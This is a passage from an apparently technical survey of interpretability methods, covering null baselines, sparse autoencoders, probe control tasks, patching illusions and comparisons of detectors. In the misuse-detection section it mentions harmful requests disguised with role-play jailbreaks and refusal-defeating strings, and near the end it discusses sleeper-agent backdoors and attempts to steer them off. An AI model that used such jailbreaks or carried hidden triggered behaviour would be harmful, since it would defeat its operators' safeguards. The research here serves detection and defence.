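A unit can reappear every time and still be arbitrary, so a more demanding check is to run the whole analysis on something that contains nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 50 false positives are expected.

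*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" to mean an explanation that researchers get from a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism. The score a method gets on such a system is its null baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders with nothing to learn

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an SAE looks much worse when it is trained on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, than on a real model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. A second version did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and a third was the model before training.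 As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

Each SAE's score came from a language model, which described 100 of its latents and then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar for the two versions. The gap was wider in small models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

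A random network can get such scores because it still passes on information about the text. Wherever the word "Tuesday" appears, the network starts from the same vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday" and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed small in random ones. The trained networks apparently have more abstract latents, but the usual score for descriptions doesn't measure abstraction. The researchers also point out that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since preserving the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation.

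*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Most of its tests used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. One baseline froze the latents' directions at random values, so training could change only which inputs activated each latent and how strongly. Another froze a random encoder, so training could change the latents' directions and thresholds but not what they responded to. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction started at random and could move only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction.

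The closest baselines scored 0.79 for variance explained, against 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single latent. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, in which researchers might copy latent values from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

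However, the soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts at a right angle to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The fully frozen baselines are stricter and explained only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance. A description concerns when a latent is active, so the relevant baseline is the random encoder. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5). Training an SAE evidently achieves something, but a high score alone doesn't show how much. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

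They also generated synthetic data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 active features out of 3,200, and each SAE had the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent. Three other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

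An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without recovering the underlying features. How badly SAEs do on real models is less clear, because the artificial features were unusually crowded. By the earlier rule of √(k/d), 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of 0.45, compared with 0.16 for 100 features in 4,096 dimensions. On the other hand, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

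### Scores that hide errors

Many language models have massive activations, which are a few entries of the activation vector that become enormous on certain tokens, often the first in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9 per cent of a layer's variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, then

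reported error ≈ (1 − w) × error on everything else

If the main direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses 30 per cent of the remaining variance has a reported error of only 0.3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers' SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the main direction.

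Massive activations also distort ablation, which researchers often use to find the most important latents. If the large signal is (10, 0), an SAE can rebuild it with one latent along (1, 0) at strength 10. It can also use two latents, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each at a strength of about 7.1, because their vertical parts cancel. Switching off the first of these two leaves (5, −5). The vertical −5 was not in the original signal, and this disturbance makes the latent look important even if the network doesn't use it. TopK training does not favour the single latent, and different training runs find different combinations.

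In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An L1 penalty favours a single latent of strength 10 over a pair whose strengths add up to 14.1. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of top latents that reappeared with another seed rose from 6 to 95 per cent. Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction, which raised the share to between 73 and 99.5 per cent in the affected models. For an existing SAE, they recommend excluding latents that partly align with that direction before ranking the rest.

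The problem doesn't affect every model. The two Gemma 2 models tested had reproducible top latents from the start. In the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the error outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the reported error, but in the original Gemma Scope it was close to the reported error. Massive activations also don't explain most of the differences between seeds, because only 44 to 68 per cent of latents across the whole dictionary had a counterpart after the remedy.

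SAE benchmarks need checks of their own. Chanin audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, by repeating them on the same SAE and following the scores during training. Where possible, Chanin also compared the scores with the true features in artificial data. Two tests failed badly:

- *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether switching off the latents for one concept damages a probe for that concept more than probes for related ones. With 50 latents switched off, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.
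- *Spurious correlation removal* measures whether switching off the latents for an irrelevant cue, such as gender, makes a biased probe less biased. It ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained for longer. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. But probing is poor at separating good SAEs from better ones. In the artificial data, single-feature probes that used 16 latents were more than 99 per cent accurate for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

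The headline results from Korznikov and colleagues show a gap of 0.03 between fully trained and partly random SAEs on the older probing test with one latent. Chanin estimates that two single runs of that test must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the test may be too noisy to show the benefit of training. The fact-editing test has a threshold of only 0.004, so noise is unlikely to explain the lack of a gap there. It is less certain that this test measures the right thing, because artificial data contains no facts to edit and Chanin therefore could not check the test against known features.

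### Probes that learn random labels

A probe can produce an artefact by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always have tag 12. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

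| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe learned random labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Measuring it can change conclusions about the network as well as the probe. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

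Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that words in real language are ambiguous, whereas a word in the control task always has the same tag. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore rewards memorisation more than the real task does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. A low control score may therefore mean that the network makes words hard to tell apart rather than that the probe is bad at memorising.

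More recent studies design the control around a shortcut that the probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have predicted success just from how far along the model was in its reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but removed any other pattern. All 50 real probes had a higher AUC than the controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the controls did no better than guessing whether a count was odd or even, at about 50 per cent accuracy, while the real probes were almost perfect.

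Random labels test whether the probe is doing the work. To test whether the network's training matters, researchers can keep the real labels and randomise the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes repeating the analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test with 100 random versions of BERT, another early language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers.

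The other layers may still contain the information. A word such as "terrible" reveals a review's sentiment before the network processes it, and that information can survive a pass through random layers. The probe can still be used to detect bad reviews, but its accuracy is no evidence that BERT works out the sentiment itself. The same test on place names gave a more positive result. In Pythia-160M, the token embeddings explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, while trained layers slightly increased it, and the difference between them was statistically clear by the end of the network.

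### Descriptions that change with the texts

An apparent meaning can also come from the texts that researchers happen to read. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the sentences that produced the highest values for entry 221 of BERT's final activation vector. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. The entry seems to have a clear meaning in each set of texts, but the three meanings are unrelated.

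The entries the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80 per cent of entries and 82 per cent of random directions, but in only 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The researchers attribute this partly to the geometry of the activation space, where similar sentences lie close together and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble one another.

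Bolukbasi and colleagues call these entries neurons, but they are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, not units in an MLP layer. The architecture gives those coordinates little meaning of their own, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. The study is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons, but much stronger evidence against describing any unit, including an SAE latent, from its top examples in a single dataset.

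In November 2026, testingthewaters raised a similar objection to the results in favour of neurons, asking which prompts and documents they were based on. Interpretability is partly meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where researchers need them most. They suggested checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If a neuron's description is "chemistry" and the prompt is obviously about chemistry, the description adds nothing. A good first test is to write the descriptions from one kind of text and score them on another.

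### Patches through a dormant pathway

Even if an experiment on a unit changes the model's output, the network may not normally use that unit. In patching, a common experiment of this kind, researchers copy part of the activation vector for one input into the vector for another and see whether the output changes to match. Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a patch can succeed through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally.

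Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which an activation vector has three numbers and the output is the sum of the second and third. The first number differs between inputs A and B but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both inputs. Only the third accounts for the actual difference in output between A and B.

| Activation vector | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
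| Input A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, with its component along (1, 1, 0) copied from A | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| B, with its first two numbers copied from A | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, with only its second number copied from A | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) gives exactly the right output, even though the patch doesn't change the third number. It takes the difference in the first number, which the network ignores, and writes half of it into the second, which is normally dormant. The last two rows show how to catch the error. Copying the first two numbers in full has no effect, and neither does copying only the part of the direction that can influence the output.

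This also happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Makelov and colleagues' work on GPT-2, where patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire layer gave −8 per cent on the same scale. Checking for unusually large patches won't always help, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations. In the example, the lengths are 1.4 and 2.2. A direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole layer, so such a result doesn't prove that the effect is an illusion. Wu and colleagues have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

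Ablation can also make a part look unimportant when the network has a backup for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a hypothetical network in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1. If researchers switch off B, the output is still correct, so A seems to explain everything, but switching off A makes B seem to explain everything. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Forcing A to be 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B, and doing the same to B rules out the one that uses only A.

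The paper generalises this by scoring an explanation e on a chosen set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over the questions of the gap between e's answer and the network's

The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L. Adding questions can rule out candidates that were perfect on all the earlier ones. If several candidates still tie, researchers should report all of them. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the real pathway from the other candidates, and the paper offers no general solution.

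### Choosing the right baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways to go wrong. First, an estimate may be unstable, as when SAE benchmark scores change between runs. Second, even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit poorly. Third, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Fourth, researchers may measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses what the probe detects. Null baselines help most with this fourth mistake, if they match the claim.

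| Unit | Suitable null baseline | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Random directions in the same layer | The network's own axes add nothing |
| Linear probe | The same probe on control labels | The probe is memorising |
| Linear probe | The same labels on a random network | The information was already in the input |
| SAE latent | An SAE on a random network | The score reflects the text, not what the network learned |
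| SAE latent | An SAE with a random encoder or random directions | Training the SAE adds little |
| Subspace or curved shape | A subspace of the same size in a random orientation | Many subspaces would fit as well |
| Piece of the weights | The same decomposition of random weights | The method finds pieces in any network |
| Verbal description | A description of a different activation | The describer is guessing |

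These checks can take little compute, because rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require a new language model, and 20 repetitions are enough for a significant result. But beating a null baseline is a minimal requirement, as noted in the paper. It rules out one alternative explanation but doesn't show that the proposed one is right.

### Five criteria and the claims they support

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that people often confuse. Recoverability means that a method finds the structure that is really there. Interpretability means that a unit's description makes specific, correct predictions. Faithfulness means that the unit is part of the network's normal computation. Utility means that the unit helps with a stated task. The tests in this literature fall under five criteria, which support different claims.

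| Criterion | Claim it mainly supports | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Beats a suitable null baseline | Any of the four, by ruling out an artefact | Other artefacts may remain |
| Predicts new cases, including hard negatives | Interpretability | The network may not use the unit |
| Survives retraining | Recoverability | A method can repeat the same mistake |
| Has the predicted causal effect through the normal pathway | Faithfulness | Backups can hide an effect, and other pathways can imitate one |
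| Beats simpler rivals with the same information | Utility | A useful unit may say little about the network |

Hard negatives are especially important for testing descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 random ones that didn't. A description can pass this test even if it is much too broad. For the strongest evidence, Lamsiyah and colleagues also want the description to distinguish the latent from others with similar meanings.

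Retraining a sparse autoencoder is only an indirect test of whether it can recover the true features. Researchers can compare latents with the true features in artificial data, but there is no agreed list of true features for a language model.

A unit doesn't have to meet all five criteria to be worth using. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks needs a detector that works on new and deliberately difficult requests and does better than cheaper methods. It doesn't matter if another training run would give a different detector. A researcher who claims that a model recognises when it is being tested needs more evidence, because an accurate probe might be responding to the style of the test questions. Changing the unit should make the model behave in a test as it does in real use, or the reverse, and the effect should run through the pathway the model normally uses.

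## Which unit best detects a known concept

When a concept has labels, researchers can compare units by building a detector from each kind and counting its mistakes on texts not used in training. A latent in a standard SAE is a linear score followed by a ReLU, so a linear probe on the same activation vector could use the latent's input direction if that were the best one. With enough correct labels, the probe should therefore do about as well as any single latent, or better. A probe on many latents can represent nonlinear functions of the activation vector because of the ReLUs, but it loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

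Researchers therefore hoped SAEs would help where labels are few, wrong or unrepresentative. In those cases, using concepts the SAE has already learned might keep a classifier from fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no questions. These ranged from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

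Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples. Five baselines used the raw activation vector: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the five baselines would improve results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation examples and recorded its AUC on the test set, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. Adding a method can lower the test AUC. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88, adding the SAE probe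 changes the choice and lowers the test AUC by 0.01.

The two lead authors were at first excited to see SAEs win on some very noisy datasets, but they had been comparing the best test scores. When they chose the method by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance which one would win.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways.

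| Difficulty | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

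For label noise and shifted data, one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression, because the validation examples no longer resembled the test examples and couldn't be used to choose a probe.

The result for scarce data is the most surprising, because a short list of meaningful latents should help most when there are few labels. One possible reason is that choosing latents can itself cause overfitting. Suppose 1,000 latents vary at random across ten texts, five with the concept and five without. About eight of them will separate the two groups perfectly by chance, and ten labels are too few to distinguish these from a latent that tracks the concept.

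On the shifted data, the main problem was instead that relevant latents were evidently too narrow. One latent detected "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not reveal this limitation. The researchers also used a language model's relevance ranking to drop latents that seemed unrelated to the task, but this raised the AUC by only 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

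One latent, which responded to ungrammatical text, did outperform other probes on mislabelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested it on CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and logistic regression did worst. But all three methods had about the same accuracy overall, so the single latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It is too simple to learn the labellers' mistakes, but it also misses some distinctions that they got right.

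Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Why earlier tests favoured SAEs

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE probes detected biology-related misuse slightly better than a baseline that used raw activations. The SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. They pooled the baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the activation vector.

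Max-pooling the residual stream over tokens before applying a probe makes for an unfair comparison, because the stream's coordinates have little meaning of their own. Suppose one text has the token vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and another has (2, 2) and (0, 0). A probe along (1, −1) scores 2 on the first token of the first text and 0 on both tokens of the second. After max-pooling, both texts become (2, 2), and no probe can distinguish them.

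Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 randomly chosen datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline 2.2 per cent of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat it 19.6 per cent of the time, but the baseline still read only the last token. The researchers then added an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and used validation scores to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baseline. The SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

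On the task of recognising places in Manhattan, a last-token probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.78, the best SAE probe reached 0.81, and an attention probe reached 0.87. Most of the SAE's apparent advantage came from reading more of the text, which a probe on raw activations can also do.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. Their SAE probes pooled over tokens and used every latent, converted to on or off, but their baselines used only a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues converted latents to on or off, their own SAE probes got worse.

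These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, but not necessarily all of it. Bricken and colleagues used a single dataset, which Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain, and it may be one of the few on which SAEs really do better.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

A misuse detector must work on requests that don't resemble its training examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected SAEs to have an advantage, because a probe built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns.

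The training set had 4,046 examples, a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, including role-play prompts and a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

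A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on around 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspected that the SAEs, trained on ordinary text, lacked concepts specific to chat. Training them further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

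Smith and colleagues then trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar test data, this lowered the score by only 0.002. On unfamiliar data, it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the one trained further on chat. So at least part of the problem is information missing from the SAE's reconstruction, which a test on familiar data would hardly have revealed.

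The SAE did help improve the data used to train the linear probe. While inspecting latents, the researchers noticed that one of those that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and they acknowledge that a linear probe trained on the uncorrected data would presumably have learned these differences.

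Max-pooling made little difference in this experiment. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about a request at the token that ends the user's turn, so a detector that reads only that token misses little. If so, pooling should matter most for texts where the evidence stays spread across many tokens, whichever unit the detector uses.

This experiment was only one reason the team reduced its SAE research. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had found the same for detecting deception. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow settings. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing successes shouldn't be so hard to find. They thought the field had over-invested in SAEs but still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained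 behaviour, a view the team developed in its strategy post that December.

The agreement between the two studies is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because they share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and both mainly used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The Llama results, which used SAEs from another group, are the best sign that the finding isn't specific to one set of SAEs.

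### One step or many

Some researchers suspect that the trouble is the way SAEs read their dictionaries. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, compare two ways to infer which concepts are present in an activation vector. An SAE does it in one pass through a fixed encoder. Classical sparse coding searches afresh for each input. It starts with every concept at zero, checks what remains unexplained, and repeatedly corrects its guess:

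z ← ReLU(z + η[Dᵀ(h − Dz) − λ])

Here D is the dictionary, η is the step size, and λ is a small penalty that keeps most entries at zero. FISTA, the algorithm in the paper, is a faster version of this procedure.

In the earlier example of three concepts in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a one-pass encoder estimates each concept at half its true strength when two occur together. With η = 2/3 and a negligible penalty, the repeated search raises each estimate from 0 to 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.80 in its first four steps, and eventually to 1.

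A linear probe can fail on the same example when concepts occur in a new combination. Suppose its training data pairs A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A difference-of-means probe for A then has the direction (1.5, 0.87) and a threshold of zero.

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Probe's score for A | A's strength after repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 1 |
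| B and C (training) | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | 0 |
| A and C (new) | (0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 1 |

In training, the absence of C predicted the label as well as the presence of A did. An input that contains both A and C therefore scores exactly at the threshold, and the probe will miss A if C is slightly stronger.

In a rough estimate by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with a million concepts and 100 of them active at once, sparse coding needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while linear readings need about 20,000. Many language models fall in between, with about 4,096 dimensions. The estimate leaves out constant factors and concerns the recovery of all the concepts, so a probe for one common concept may still work well.

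In tests on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, the sparse-coding algorithm FISTA was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations of concepts when given the true dictionary. The problem is therefore solvable, but no one has the true dictionary of a language model. When the algorithm also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92 per cent with up to 500 concepts, against 83 per cent for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it did worse than the probe.

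To find out what was limiting the SAEs, the researchers kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, so the one-pass encoder was not the main problem. Many of the dictionary's directions were wrong, and a better encoder can't correct them. The paper's introduction describes the encoder as brittle, but its experiments point mostly to the dictionary. More training data didn't fix the SAEs either, although in a test with 100 concepts it let classical dictionary learning recover nearly all of them.

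The results on real models are much less dramatic. On eight text-classification datasets, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared probes on three kinds of input.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vector | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

For Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six, but its average lead over the raw activations was less than two texts in a thousand. The test data also resembled the training data. No public benchmark of natural text withholds particular combinations of concepts from training, so the failure that motivated the paper hasn't been tested on natural text. The linear probe for harmful intent was nearly perfect, which suggests that some realistic shifts in the data are much easier to handle than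 the artificial ones.

### Neurons chosen without labels

All the detectors described so far needed labelled examples, if only to select the latents. Shone and Dunlap asked how well neurons detect harmful text without them. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words the J-lens gave for their output vectors. The selected neuron's activation then served as the detector, so no training was needed.

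These neurons generally did better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison with the search methods is fairer because they don't use labels either. A keyword search misses a request that avoids the listed words, whereas a neuron in a later layer can respond to what the model has inferred from context. This could help detect a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples of it.

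The better performance of trained classifiers is less informative about neurons in particular, because a classifier that reads a whole layer could put all its weight on the neuron Shone and Dunlap chose. With enough labels, it should do at least as well as that neuron. The experiment also can't be used to rank neurons against SAE latents, because Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues used labels to pick their latents. The steering and auditing experiments in the same post test other uses of neurons.

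### When no single unit matches the concept

An SAE with perfect latents can still detect a concept less well than a linear probe if people have grouped many different things under one name. Suppose harmful requests come in 20 equally common kinds, and an SAE has a flawless latent for each. The best single latent catches 5 per cent of harmful requests and has an AUC of only 0.525, barely better than guessing. Sixteen latents together reach 0.90. A linear probe can add the 20 directions together and, if they don't overlap, detect every request.

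In one physics model, an SAE keeps information but spreads it across latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, which works out where neutrinos came from using flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on those summaries. A linear probe predicted the error in PolarBERT's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed validation for this task. To pass, a latent normally needed an AUC of at least 0.75 and had to keep working when the researchers compared events with similar brightness and numbers of light pulses.

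The SAE explained 99.4 per cent of the variance, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the reason. For several properties of an event's shape, the researchers also measured how much of the variation a linear model could predict from the whole vector, from all the latents together and from the best single latent.

| Property of the event | Whole vector | All latents | Best latent | Latents needed for 90% of the all-latent score |
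|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of light | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the full set of latents was as informative as the original vector. Someone who tested only single latents might have concluded that the model barely represents an event's shape.

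The choice of layer can produce the same false impression. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no usable latent for depth in the detector at the final layer, where the best one had an AUC of 0.598. At layer 2, a single latent reached 0.986. Some other concepts did have their own latent at the final layer. For example, one latent detected bright, low-noise events with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best-matching principal component.

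When an SAE detects a concept less well than a linear probe, the SAE may have discarded the information or spread it over many latents, or the concept may be a human grouping with no counterpart in the network. Smith and colleagues considered similar explanations for their own result and couldn't decide between them. They added that a good dictionary may represent misleading patterns, such as the presence of question marks, just as clearly as relevant ones. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues also allow that the network's true features might help only slightly.

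For anyone who has labels and wants a detector, a probe on the raw activations is the sensible place to start, regardless of why an SAE lacks a single latent for the concept. The reason matters a great deal to anyone hoping to find concepts by reading an SAE's latents. If the dictionary is missing the concept, better training might add it. But if the network has no single feature for harmful intent, even a perfect dictionary won't contain one, and the reader would have to know which latents to combine.

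## Which unit best explains and changes what a model does

A direction that reveals a behaviour may be useless for controlling it. Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger). In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a probe direction from the same six questions Anthropic had used and tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The probe direction may track something that accompanies the backdoor without causing it.

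To find out which units affect a model's output, researchers have to change them and see how the output changes. With an SAE, they first have to make sure they are changing only the latent they intend to.

### Switching off one latent and nothing else

Suppose the activation vector is h = (3, 1), and an SAE with no constant term has one active latent, with direction (1, 0) and value 2. The SAE reconstructs (2, 0) and misses (1, 1). The error-preserving edit introduced earlier gives

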